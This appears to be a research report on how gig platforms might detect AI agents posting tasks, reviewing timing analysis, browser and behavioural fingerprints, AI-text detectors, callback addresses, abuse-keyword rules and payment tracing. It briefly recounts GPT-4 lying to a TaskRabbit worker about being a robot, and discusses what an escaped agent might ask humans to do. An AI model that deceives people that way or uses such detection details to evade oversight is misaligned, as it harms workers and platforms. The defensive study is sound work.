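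The two Moltbook studies probably got different results mainly because they counted different things. Li used only posts, since an agent may answer a mention immediately, outside its schedule. Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments. An agent that wakes every half hour, writes ten comments in a few seconds and goes back to sleep has a regular schedule but very irregular gaps between comments, and a single coefficient mixes the two.

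### A better use of posting times

A team would do better to separate the bursts from the schedule, one account at a time:

1. Sort the account's postings by time and group those less than, say, ten minutes apart into one burst.
2. Within each burst, compare the gaps with the length of the text. At 40 words a minute, a 150-word description takes nearly four minutes to type, so a 28-second gap means that the text was ready beforehand or that software wrote it.
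3. Take the starting time of each burst and check whether the starts fall at the same point in some repeating cycle, such as ten past every fourth hour.
4. Leave out any gap that spans an outage of the site.

Step 3 detects an agent that posts on one waking in four, which the coefficient misses, but it needs enough bursts to make chance matches rare. Three random starting times will fall within the same ten-minute stretch of a four-hour cycle about once in 190 tries, and five will do so about once in 66,000. A team that tries 50 different cycle lengths on 100,000 accounts should expect around 75 chance matches if each account has five bursts, and fewer than one if each has seven.

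A person who posts at nine every morning also fits a four-hour cycle, because 24 is a multiple of four. A match is stronger evidence of an AI agent if the starting times are spread around the clock, including hours when the account holder would normally be asleep. Even then, the posts may come from a firm's scheduled script rather than an AI agent.

Most requesters will never post often enough for any of these methods to work. On Moltbook, where posting was free and the instructions encouraged it, 82% of accounts had fewer than five posts. On RentAHuman, the five busiest software accounts made 49 of the 99 software postings, and at most 11 of the 28 identifiers could have reached five postings. A household that needs a plumber may post once a year, and an agent that needs someone to pass one identity check may post only once. Grouping linked accounts would lengthen the record if the links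 are correct.

Messages are a more promising source of timing data. The median RentAHuman task in February had 29 applications, so even a requester who posts once may have dozens of chances to reply. Eziz found that when Moltbook accounts replied to comments at all, they typically did so within seconds. A requester who answers applicants in five seconds at any hour, with text that responds to what each one wrote, is probably using software that can process language. An instant stock reply is much weaker evidence, since ordinary businesses send those too. Nobody seems to have tested reply times on a gig platform, and outsiders can't because they don't have access to the messages.

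### Handshakes, headers, mouse and keyboard

A single browser session can be enough to detect an AI agent, because the platform can record evidence at several levels while a visitor fills in the task form on the web.

Before a page loads, the browser and the server agree on how to encrypt their traffic, in an exchange called a TLS handshake. The browser opens it with a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Different browsers and programs send different lists, so the list works as a rough fingerprint of the software. The browser then attaches headers to each request, which are short lines that give details such as the browser's name and the user's preferred language. Finally, a script on the page can record mouse movements, key presses, scrolling and clicks.

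Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, collected all of these from six agent systems: AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern. The handshakes were the least informative because all six systems drove browsers based on Chrome, so their lists were nearly identical. The clearest difference was which encryption method the browser preferred, and that probably depended on the machine's processor rather than on the agent.

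The headers were more useful. Every request from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT identified the browser as "headless" Chrome, a version that runs without a visible window, and none included a preferred language. Browser Use's headers looked more ordinary, but 89% of its requests combined header values in ways that a real browser wouldn't. For example, the headers on a request for an image embedded in a page might indicate that the request didn't come from any page. Skyvern's headers were close to a normal browser's.

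Mouse and keyboard behaviour separated agents from people most clearly. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and write a forum post on a test website. The students' pointers moved across the screen in small, continuous steps, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the spot to be clicked. Three agents pasted their text. One of them, ChatGPT Agent, sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while pasting with the Windows shortcut. Claude normally filled a field in one step without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus did press keys, but with average pauses of 1 to 10 milliseconds. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and they often pressed the next key before releasing the last.

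An existing bot filter may miss nearly all AI agent sessions. Wang and colleagues reran the seven agents' tasks with the free AI-bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic. The controls stopped only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The researchers' own classifier, a program trained on labelled sessions, recognised all seven. The study didn't include Cloudflare's paid products, which might do better.

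### How far to trust a perfect score

Kang and colleagues call their system MARK. They ran each agent through seven test pages 30 times, asked 30 people to do the same, and added 90 visits by three traditional web crawlers, which are programs that follow links and copy pages. They then trained a classifier on four kinds of evidence and tested it on visits left out of the training data. The table gives its overall accuracy and its F1 score for two of the groups. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect.

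| Evidence | Accuracy, all groups | F1, people | F1, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Handshake | 76.7% | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Headers | 82.0% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Mouse, keyboard and page behaviour | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four combined | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which produced no behaviour to record. The zeros for Gemini arose because the classifier could not tell it apart from other agents with almost the same handshake and headers. They matter little for a gig platform that only wants to know whether a person is at the keyboard.

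A platform might want to classify a visitor before the form is complete. After three requests, the combined evidence gave an average F1 of a little over 0.6. Handshakes and headers provided most of the useful evidence at that stage, since little behaviour had accumulated. The score measures how well the system identified the exact type of visitor, so it probably understates how well the system would separate agents from people. The paper doesn't report that figure for this stage.

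The 100% is much less impressive than it sounds because all 30 people used the same laptop, which belonged to the authors, and the classifier may have learned to recognise it. Kang and colleagues checked for this by removing the details most closely tied to a particular machine. The F1 for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 on handshakes and barely changed on headers, and the classifier still scored perfectly on behaviour. But a laptop's trackpad, keyboard and screen size also affect behaviour, and the check could not rule out that influence without other machines.

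The test pages may also have made detection easier. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last exercise in all 30 of their runs, and the behavioural evidence included which pages a visitor had opened. A classifier could therefore detect these agents from the skipped exercise alone, without using their mouse movements, but a form for posting a cleaning job would not provide that clue.

Wang and colleagues give a better idea of what happens when the task changes. Their participants used their own computers. Using behaviour alone, their classifier had an F1 above 0.99 when trained and tested on the same three tasks, but between 0.63 and 0.80 when trained on two tasks and tested on the third. Adding browser details such as screen size and fonts raised the F1 on the third task to between 0.93 and 0.97, although some of those details may reflect the researchers' own test machines. A platform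 would therefore need to collect examples on its own posting form.

Neither study included enough people to measure the false positive rate precisely. A test that wrongly flags none of 30 people could still have a true false positive rate of nearly 10%. With 56 people, the rate could still be about 5%. On a platform where people post 9,500 tasks, those rates would mean about 950 and 475 wrongly flagged postings.

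The tests also included few or none of the people most likely to be mistaken for agents. Phone users have no mouse pointer, people who navigate by keyboard because of a disability barely move one, and dictation software may fill a field without any key presses. Many requesters will write the task elsewhere, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and paste it in, so a rule that treated pasting as proof of an agent would wrongly flag many of them.

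Fingerprints also change between versions, even when nobody is trying to hide. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent paste its text, while in the MARK tests ChatGPT entered it character by character. Wang and colleagues also saw Skyvern press keys for the last 20 characters of a long text, while Kang and colleagues recorded almost no key presses from it. The two groups tested different versions and set-ups, and a platform would face the same variety. Neither group tested its classifier on agents released later.

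Even a correct result identifies only who operated the browser, which may not be who wrote the task. A person may have dictated every word to a browser agent, or typed what a model composed, as in the GPT-4 test. A session can also be mixed, if an agent fills in the form and its owner reads it and clicks "post".

### Postings that never pass through a browser

Postings that arrive through an API or MCP connection have no browser session. The requester's software sends the finished task straight to the server as structured data. No page loads, so the platform's script never runs and can't record pointer movements or typing. Similarly, the crawlers in the MARK study fetched pages without running the scripts on them, and left no interaction data in any of their 90 visits.

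The server still receives a handshake and some headers, but these identify only the program that made the connection. Each crawler had a stable handshake that distinguished it from the others. Similarly, a platform might learn that a posting came from a common Python library, but a cleaning firm's weekly script and an AI agent could both use that library. The handshake adds little because the team already knows from the access channel that software sent the task.

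When a task is posted without a browser session, the platform can still get one by requiring a step on its website, as Upwork does for funding a milestone. It can then examine mouse and keyboard activity during the payment. If that activity looks human, a person was probably present for the payment, although they may never have read the task.

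## Reading the wording and content of tasks

Every posting contains text, so a team can read it even when there is no browser session to examine. The style may show whether a language model wrote the text, and the content shows what the requester wants done.

### How AI-text detectors work

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It tends to choose tokens that other models would also find likely, while people are less predictable. The simplest detectors run a text through a language model, give each token a score for how machine-like it looks, and take the average:

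s = (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and φ(xᵢ) is the score of token i given the tokens before it, such as its log-probability under the model. The detector flags the text if s is above a threshold. Binoculars, a free detector, compares how improbable the text is under two related models.

According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much the surprise varies across the text. Two other commercial detectors, Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

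### Error rates on short texts

Task descriptions are short, which is a problem for any method that averages over tokens. An average of ten numbers varies more than an average of 200, so more human texts end up above the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculated how much this matters when someone sets the threshold on long texts and then applies it to short ones. If the average human score is the same at every length, the false positive rate at length n is:

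1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

Here n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, z is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the average human score at that length, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. A false positive rate of 1% at length n₀ rises to 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter of it.

They then tested three free detectors on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, with AI text from two small open models. Binoculars did best. The third column below shows its false positive rate with a threshold meant to give 5% at 200 tokens. The last column shows its recall after they reset the threshold for each length to keep false positives near 5%.

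| Tokens | Words, roughly | False positives, one threshold | Recall, threshold reset for each length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 40 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 75 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 150 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

A task's title is about ten tokens long, and a fairly full description would be 200. Even at that length, Binoculars missed four in ten AI texts.

Commercial detectors do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested some on passages of under 50 words, because job boards and gig sites often have texts that short. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Pangram missed very few AI passages except in news, where it missed 22% of those by Claude Opus 4. GPTZero missed 44% of the same news passages and up to 20% of restaurant reviews. The news figures mean little,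 since the percentages imply only about nine short news passages per model. Originality.ai rejected some texts as too short.

Recent versions of AI-text detectors are nearly always right on longer texts when nobody has told the model to disguise its style. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Of 297 passages that newer AI models wrote from a simple prompt, Pangram missed none, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one.

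None of these tests used task descriptions, and error rates vary with the kind of text. With 50-token passages, one of Janga and Zhan's thresholds wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia extracts but 0.8% of news. Janga and Zhan also cite earlier work in which several detectors flagged non-native speakers' English as AI-written, which would be a serious fault on a platform with requesters in dozens of countries.

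A platform with job posts from before ChatGPT's release can use them to measure a detector's false positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram this way, using admissions essays from before the release, which are almost certainly human-written. Upwork has job posts that old, but RentAHuman has none from before 2026.

In the same study, both detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, could return a "mixed" verdict, meaning that a text seems part human and part AI. False positives were rare when only a clear "AI" verdict counted. When "mixed" counted too, Pangram's false positive rate was much higher. GPTZero's rose only slightly, but it rose about tenfold when less confident verdicts were also accepted. Task postings that a person has drafted and a chatbot has tidied, or the reverse, are likely to get this unreliable "mixed" verdict.

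### People post AI-written tasks too

Even a detector that made no mistakes would show only that a model wrote the text, and many human requesters now use models to write their tasks.

The best evidence comes from a large online labour market that, in June and July 2023, offered some new employers an AI draft of their first job post. Employers who accepted the offer typed a sentence or two about the job and received a full description with a list of skills. In *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) found that employers took the AI draft for 75% of the posts where they had the choice. Most of these employers didn't edit the draft, according to MIT Sloan. The drafts were written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now a very old model.

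The share seems to have been much lower on LinkedIn, where *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that models wrote or modified about 3% of job postings after ChatGPT came out. The estimate was higher for organisations with ten employees or fewer, at 7–9% for jobs such as sales and engineering and about 15% for scientists. A thesis version of the same work, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), puts the overall share at 3–4% and finds the fastest growth among young companies. These figures describe the early years of chatbots, and the share today is probably much higher.

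Like the labour market in the experiment, Upwork supplies its own tool, an assistant called Uma. Uma generates job posts for clients, reviews proposals and conducts interviews, according to a record from Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions. Clients can also connect ChatGPT to Upwork and have it draft their posts.

Suppose agents originated 500 of a platform's 10,000 postings, and people used AI to write half of the other 9,500. A perfect AI-text detector would flag 5,250 postings, but only 500 of those would come from agents, so its precision would be 9.5%. Picking postings at random would give a precision of 5%. If people used AI for three-quarters of their postings, as in the experiment, the detector's precision would fall to 6.6%.

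A platform can improve on this a little by keeping a copy of every draft its own tool produces. If a posting closely matches a stored draft, the team knows where the AI wording came from and can ignore it. This doesn't help with requesters who wrote their task using a separate chatbot, because the platform has no record of those drafts.

### Titles that look alike

Software that posts many tasks may fill in the same template each time. To look for templates on RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar compared every pair of titles with SequenceMatcher, a standard tool in the Python programming language. It finds the longest run of characters that two titles share, then repeats the search in the text to the left and right of it. The similarity is:

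2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two titles. Identical titles score 1 and titles with nothing in common score 0. Mehta and Deshkumar grouped titles that scored above 0.7 and found 55 clusters among the 303 tasks. Some clusters came from a single account, such as a series of software jobs from one MCP connection. They write that such uniformity is inconsistent with "independent manual composition".

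That is true, but people sometimes copy their last advert and change a word. The measure also gives high scores to titles from strangers. "Need a plumber in Leeds" and "Need a painter in Leeds", from two unrelated households, score 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 for "Photograph a bakery in Leeds" and "Photograph a bakery in York", which a program might well produce from a template.

Mehta and Deshkumar don't report how often titles posted by hand through the web page fell into clusters, so nobody can tell whether 55 is a lot. Repetition was fairly common on the same site in May, when YeckehZaare's rule for duplicate texts would have removed 42 of 779 listings, most of which came from requesters with a "human" label. AI drafts make the problem worse. In the labour market experiment, posts from employers who had been offered a draft were more alike than other employers' posts, and *Generative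 AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) describes them as more generic.

Comparing whole descriptions would work better than comparing titles, especially if platforms first removed place names and stock phrases. Even then, a match would mostly show that two postings share a source, which is more useful for linking accounts than for recognising an AI.

### What the messages add

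A conversation gives a team much more text than a posting does, along with the reply times discussed above. It also lets a worker test directly by asking whether the requester is an AI.

Asking whether a task's poster is an AI is useful only if the answer is yes. GPT-4 denied being a robot when a TaskRabbit worker asked, while Luna reportedly admitted to being an AI when applicants asked directly, so a denial could come from a person or from an agent that lies. An admission is decent evidence that the poster is an agent, though a person might say it as a joke.

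AI wording in messages, like AI wording in a posting, may come from a human client using an AI tool. Upwork lets clients message freelancers from inside ChatGPT, and a client may have switched on Uma, Upwork's AI, to conduct the interview. Workers use AI tools too. Cui, Dias and Ye found that workers on one freelance platform had used the site's own AI tool for 17% of all cover letters.

Asking who is responsible for the task might be more useful than asking whether the poster is human, which the answer alone can't confirm. A team can check a name or company against the account's identity and payment records.

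These checks only work if the conversation stays on the platform. According to Eurofound, Upwork has enforced a ban on exchanging contact details before a contract starts since September 2025. On RentAHuman in February, many requesters told workers to continue on WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat, where the site's staff can't read the messages.

### Signs that software will read the result

Some postings show how the result will be delivered. A person who wants photos of a shop will usually ask the worker to upload or email them. A program may instead give a callback address, which is a web address set up to receive the result.

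One requester on RentAHuman, GroundAssist, worked this way. It used two API keys to post tasks asking workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Workers had to supply the number dialled, the time of the call and the exact hours, and submit them to an address in the description. Mehta and Deshkumar found two unusual kinds of address in these tasks:

- **A Cloudflare tunnel.** This is a public web address that forwards whatever it receives to a program on somebody's own machine. Developers use tunnels to test software without renting a server.
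- **127.0.0.1:8000.** On any computer, 127.0.0.1 means "this computer", and 8000 is the number of a port on which a program may be listening. A worker who opened this address would have reached their own laptop, where nothing was waiting.

The second address is clearly a mistake. It works only on the machine where the receiving program runs, so the most likely explanation is that software inserted its own local address into the text and nobody checked it from the worker's side. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that an automated process was running on the same machine as the posting agent. They also describe the whole loop as free of human review, but they could not observe this, and somebody may have read every result after it arrived.

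Callback addresses are good evidence of automation but, like API keys, weak evidence of an AI agent. For example, a company that maintains a directory of opening hours could use a callback address with an ordinary script.

A team would also have to distinguish callbacks from other links. On RentAHuman, 33 postings contained an outside web address, including 13% of the API and MCP postings and 10% of the web postings, so a link alone is almost useless for telling the two groups apart. On a site with many programming jobs, even 127.0.0.1 may come from a human client who pasted in an error message to get a bug fixed. The rule should apply only when the posting tells the worker to send the result to that address. It will then flag few postings, but most of them should be automated.

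Other hints are easier to fake. An MCP account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with exact dimensions and camera holes, and explained "I need a body." An account called "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the GPS data left in the files. An agent may well have written both, but a person can also write in the voice of a robot, and some people surely will on a site with the slogan "Robots need your body."

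### Seven rules for abusive tasks

A posting's text is also evidence of what the task is for, whoever wrote it. Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 postings, marked those that seemed relevant to security, and sorted those into six classes of abuse. They then wrote seven simple rules using keyword patterns and numerical limits, and checked which postings the rules would have flagged.

| Rule | Flagged | Abusive, by their count |
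|---|---|---|
| Asks workers to create accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Hands out shared logins | 4 | 4 |
| Moves contact or payment off the platform | 18 | 18 |
| Asks for login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Offers many places at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Asks for social media follows | 5 | 5 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 51 |

These figures don't agree with the rest of the paper. If they are correct, the rules have a precision of 98%, with one false positive, which would be remarkable for a few lines of code.

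The six classes contain 8 postings for account fraud, 4 for impersonation, 12 for reconnaissance, 5 for social media manipulation, 1 for login codes and 5 for referral fraud. These add up to 35, but the number of different postings is slightly lower because two belonged to two classes. The paper credits the rules with finding 51 postings and describes every security-relevant posting as having a class, so at least 16 are unaccounted for.

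The rule about many places at a low price has the same problem by itself. No posting in the impersonation or login-code classes offered more than one place, so the rule could have matched at most 30 of the 35 classified postings, but it is credited with 34. If only the 35 classified postings were abusive, the rules' precision would be 67% at best, and they would have wrongly flagged at least 17 of the other 268 postings, or about 6%.

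The test would be too easy even if the totals agreed. Mehta and Deshkumar labelled the postings, wrote the rules knowing which ones they had to catch, and then tested the rules on the same postings. They argue that labelling first prevented circularity. It did stop the rules from shaping the original labels, but they changed two labels after the rules had flagged borderline cases. A fair test would use postings that nobody had looked at while writing the rules.

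Some of the labels are debatable too. The reconnaissance class includes the calls about library opening hours. An MCP account called "Clawdia" asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink, and the coders marked this request as security-relevant. The two coders agreed well, but that doesn't make their labels correct.

The rules probably catch the crudest abuse, such as a posting that openly asks for a hundred email accounts with a shared password. But requesters had no reason to be subtle in the first weeks of an unmoderated site, and Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller ones would get past the rules.

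Keyword rules do badly on less blatant content. For his May audit, YeckehZaare wrote an extractor that searched listings for phrases about proof, and compared its results with careful human reading. The extractor found only 25 of the 241 listings (10.4%) that human readers identified as asking workers to prove their identity. A language model would probably do better, but its results would also need to be checked against human reading.

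### What agent-labelled listings ask for

YeckehZaare's audit is also the best attempt so far to find out whether agents ask for different things. Two coders read each listing and recorded 13 features, including photo proof, location proof, physical action and repeated checks on separate occasions. A third coder settled disagreements without seeing the automated matches. The main comparison was between the 72 listings labeled agent or bot and the 676 labeled "human".

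| Feature | Agent or bot label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo proof | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Location proof | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Physical action, location proof or repeated checks | 75.0% | 55.3% |

YeckehZaare emphasises the result in the last row (54 of 72 listings against 374 of 676). It fits a simple explanation, that agents hire people for what software can't do, but he calls this only a hypothesis, for several reasons.

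He chose the combination of three features after seeing the data. With 13 features, many combinations are possible, and some will show a large difference by chance. His statistical test gives a probability of 0.0067 for a difference at least this large if the labels didn't matter, but that figure assumes he planned the comparison beforehand.

The 72 listings are also far from independent. Removing the display name with the most agent-labelled listings lowers the share of agent listings with repeated checks from 38.9% to 8.3%, below the human figure. The three-feature difference gets larger without that name, so it doesn't depend on it, but it is still based on at most 20 names.

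The type of work explains much of the remaining difference. Research fieldwork made up 41.7% of agent-labelled listings but 7.8% of human-labelled ones, and all 30 agent-labelled fieldwork listings had at least one of the three features. Of the other 42 agent-labelled listings, 57% did, close to the overall figure for human-labelled listings. When YeckehZaare left out fieldwork and compared listings within the same category, the odds of having at least one feature were still 1.9 times as high for agent-labelled listings, but the 95% interval of 0.8 to 4.3 includes no difference. The agent and human labels are also unverified.

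The combined measure may not be the best choice, because physical action alone separates agent-labelled listings from human ones better. Each measure picked out 54 agent-labelled listings, so including location proof and repeated checks added only human listings.

Neither version would make a good detector. Flagging every listing with any of the three features would catch 75% of the agent-labelled listings but also 55% of the human-labelled ones. Only 12.6% of the flagged listings would be agent-labelled, compared with 9.6% of all listings. On a site such as TaskRabbit, where nearly every task is physical, the measure would flag almost every listing.

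### Human requesters asked for the same things in 2011

An agent that nobody controls would probably need people's help to get past obstacles designed to stop software or anonymous users. It might ask them to supply accounts that require a phone number, solve CAPTCHAs, or pass an identity check and open a bank account. It might also need someone to appear on video or pick up a parcel. A team could look for such requests, but people have long made them too.

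The evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a large general freelance site, and predates by years language models that could run an account. For *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues collected 842,199 jobs posted since 2004 and read a random sample of 2,000. They classed 65.4% as legitimate and 29.2% as "dirty", and could not determine the purpose of the remaining 5.4%. Many of the dirty jobs involved fairly mild abuse, especially writing articles and placing links to raise websites in search results. But the sample also contained many of the requests an escaped agent might make.

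| Request | Freelancer.com, sample of 2,000 jobs | RentAHuman, 303 postings in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on other sites | 22 jobs, and 14 for verified accounts | 8 postings |
| CAPTCHAs or login codes | 19 jobs, all for CAPTCHAs | 1 posting, for login codes |
| Followers and other social media links | 33 jobs | 5 postings |
| Registrations that need an identity check | No separate category | 5 postings |
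| Impersonation in interviews or at work | No separate category | 4 postings |

Freelancer.com users also wanted help with false identities. iTnews' *Freelancer.com posts* describes one user who was looking for templates of EU identity documents a week after advertising for someone to write botnet software, which hijacks other people's computers.

Motoyama and colleagues also trained classifiers to find each type of job in the full collection. They found 14,328 jobs for new accounts, verified accounts and CAPTCHA solving. If a platform had treated these requests as signs of an AI agent, all of them would have been false alarms.

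The same kinds of requests on RentAHuman don't point to AI either. A bulk request for new email accounts and an offer of $60 an hour to impersonate someone in job interviews both came through the web page. Unaccountable agents might make such requests more often than people do, which would make the content weak evidence of an agent. But there is no confirmed case to study, so nobody can say whether they do or by how much.

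A task's content is much more useful for finding harm, because the platform doesn't need to know who the requester is. A request for a hundred email accounts is worth blocking whether it comes from a fraudster, a careless agent or an escaped one. Platforms could already automate part of this work in 2011, when researchers at UC San Diego applied topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, to Freelancer.com jobs and judged it an effective and largely automatic way to monitor abuse. But the method finds only requests that look harmful. It would miss an unaccountable agent's request to have a parcel collected, which would read like anyone else's.

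## Tracing payments and linking accounts

Somebody has to pay for a task even when its wording gives no sign that an AI agent posted it. Payment provenance, meaning where the money came from and who checked an identity along the way, is the most direct evidence a platform has of who is accountable for the task. Cards and wallets that appear on several accounts also help a team work out which accounts belong together.

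### Where each kind of money leads

The requester's money normally first goes to the platform or its escrow provider, so the platform can keep a record of the payment. Stablecoins, in the last row of the table, are cryptocurrencies, such as USDC, whose value is pegged to another asset.

| Payment | What the platform sees | Who checked an identity, and when | Where the trail stops |
|---|---|---|---|
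| Card | A stand-in for the card number, the last four digits, the issuing bank and country | The bank, when the customer opened the account | At the bank, which won't normally name its customer to a merchant. Some prepaid cards have no named holder |
| Bank transfer | Usually the account holder's name and account number | The bank, when the customer opened the account | At the account holder, who may be passing on someone else's money |
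| Platform credit | Its own record of how the account got the credit | Whoever checked the original payer, if there was one | At the original top-up, or nowhere if the credit was a promotion |
| Stablecoin | A wallet address and the public history of its transfers | Perhaps an exchange, when someone bought the coins | At the exchange, or at a private wallet whose owner nobody recorded |

A platform can see more of a payment's route when a client pays with a stablecoin instead of a card, but it may learn much less about the person. A card payment reveals only the last step, but a regulated bank usually knows its customer, and the police can ask the bank for the name.

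Of the 303 RentAHuman tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, 290 had prices in dollars or euros and 13 in ether, USDC or bitcoin. The listed currency doesn't show how the requester paid, which only the platform knows.

### Payment schemes built for agents

Several companies have designed payment methods for AI agents, and some of these methods give the payee more information than an ordinary card payment does. On a gig platform, the payee would usually be the platform itself.

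Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds payment details to the signed requests described earlier. Visa first vets an agent and gives it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa says the agent can then send the merchant its intent, whether the customer already has an account there, and optional payment data. If the customer consents, the agent can also share an email address, a phone number or a Payment Account Reference, which identifies the account behind a card, according to Visa's documentation. A platform could learn a good deal about the principal from these details, but not whether the principal has read the task.

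FF News reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay also requires agents to register before they can pay. The agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number. According to Eco, a payments vendor, merchants that already accept Mastercard's tokens can process this one in the same way, so a platform might not notice that an agent had paid unless it looked for the difference. With Agent Pay for Machines, Mastercard's newer service for businesses, the business approves a plan and a spending limit, and the agent then buys what it needs by itself.

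Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to recording what the principal agreed to. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed permissions that expire. One mandate covers the purchase and another covers the payment. Each can be open, setting limits within which the agent may choose, or closed, fixing a particular purchase. Mandates let an agent complete a transaction without the user's continuous involvement (*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, 2026). They can be signed with the user's own credential or with a key held by a trusted agent provider (*Beyond the Mandate*, 2026).

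For a gig platform, a closed mandate with the user's own signature is good evidence that a person agreed to the specific payment, while an open mandate signed by the provider shows only that a company vouches for the agent's authority to spend. Even a closed mandate may omit the task description unless the platform includes it in the purchase details. The technology is also still developing. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined four protocols, including AP2 and x402, and found attacks. The developers received reports of these attacks and were still working on several of the problems in September.

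x402 reveals the least. An agent asks a server for something, the server replies with a price and a wallet address, and the agent signs a stablecoin transfer. A company called a facilitator then submits the transfer to a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain) and pays the fee. The payee learns which wallet paid. Nothing on the ledger shows who controls that wallet, as Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*

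### How much agents use these schemes

The card schemes are widely available but little used. Mastercard planned to make Agent Pay available to all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season. In September, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said consumers were shopping with AI but not yet letting agents control payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026). Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners by late October, when McInerney told investors that agent payments would remain "very small" compared with the rest of the business over the coming year. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) also cites an estimate that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, or 0.2% by value.

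The figures for x402 are much larger. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. More than 87% were for less than ten cents, which suits an agent buying data or computing power, but the median RentAHuman task paid $25 per worker.

Most of the x402 payments may not have been purchases from someone else. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base up to June, totaling $44.1 million. In 21% of them, the payer and payee were the same wallet or belonged to a closed group that passed money in a circle. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. At most $20.3 million went to parties who might be independent, and only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name.

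AP2 has no public ledger of this kind, so outsiders can't count its payments. For now, a gig platform should expect most agents to pay with an ordinary card that someone has saved or handed over, as the evaluators did in the GPT-4 test.

### A valid card with an unaware owner

Suppose a bank checks a woman's passport when she opens an account. Years later, she saves her card in a coding assistant, which uses it to hire someone to test an app. The bank can confirm her identity and that the card is valid, but it hasn't seen the task, and she may not have seen it either.

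A verified card therefore proves that an accountable person exists, but not how much she knows about the task. She may have given the agent a general mandate, or forgotten that it still has her card. If someone stole the card, the platform has traced the task to the victim of the theft, not to the agent's principal.

Banks sometimes ask a cardholder to approve a payment in their app. An approval is much better evidence that a person was present, but the message typically shows only the merchant and the amount. The cardholder may see a $40 charge from Upwork and no mention of what the worker has to do. A platform could also send the task description to a phone number it had verified separately, although some agents can read their owners' messages.

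Stablecoin wallets have the same problem, because the owner funds the wallet and doesn't approve each purchase. The timing of deposits offers one small clue. Grigera Naón reports that about 90% of the active wallets that met Chainalysis's criteria received another deposit within 30 days. A recent deposit suggests someone is still looking after the agent. If an agent has been spending from a single deposit for a year, its owner may have left. The test fails if deposits are automatic or the agent earns its own money.

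### Turning shared traces into account clusters

An account cluster is a group of accounts that a team judges to be under common control because they share traces. The team can build clusters as follows:

1. **List the traces.** Treat each account as a point, or node, and record its cards, wallets, devices, network addresses and phone numbers. Add any near-duplicate task descriptions and any posting times that match those of other accounts.
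2. **Draw links.** Connect two accounts whenever they share a trace.
3. **Weight the links.** Give a rare trace more weight than a common one. A simple weight is log₁₀(N/n), where N is the number of accounts on the site and n is the number that have the trace. A trace found on one account in a thousand gets a weight of 3.
4. **Add up the weights.** Total them for each pair and drop pairs below a threshold, which the team can set using accounts whose ownership it already knows. Traces that come together, such as a card and its billing address, should count once.
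5. **Form groups.** Put accounts in the same group if a chain of surviving links connects them.
6. **Review the groups.** Have a person look at each group before anyone acts on it.

Step 5 is risky because one false link can join two large groups. A cautious team might require each account to have strong links to at least two others before adding it to a large group.

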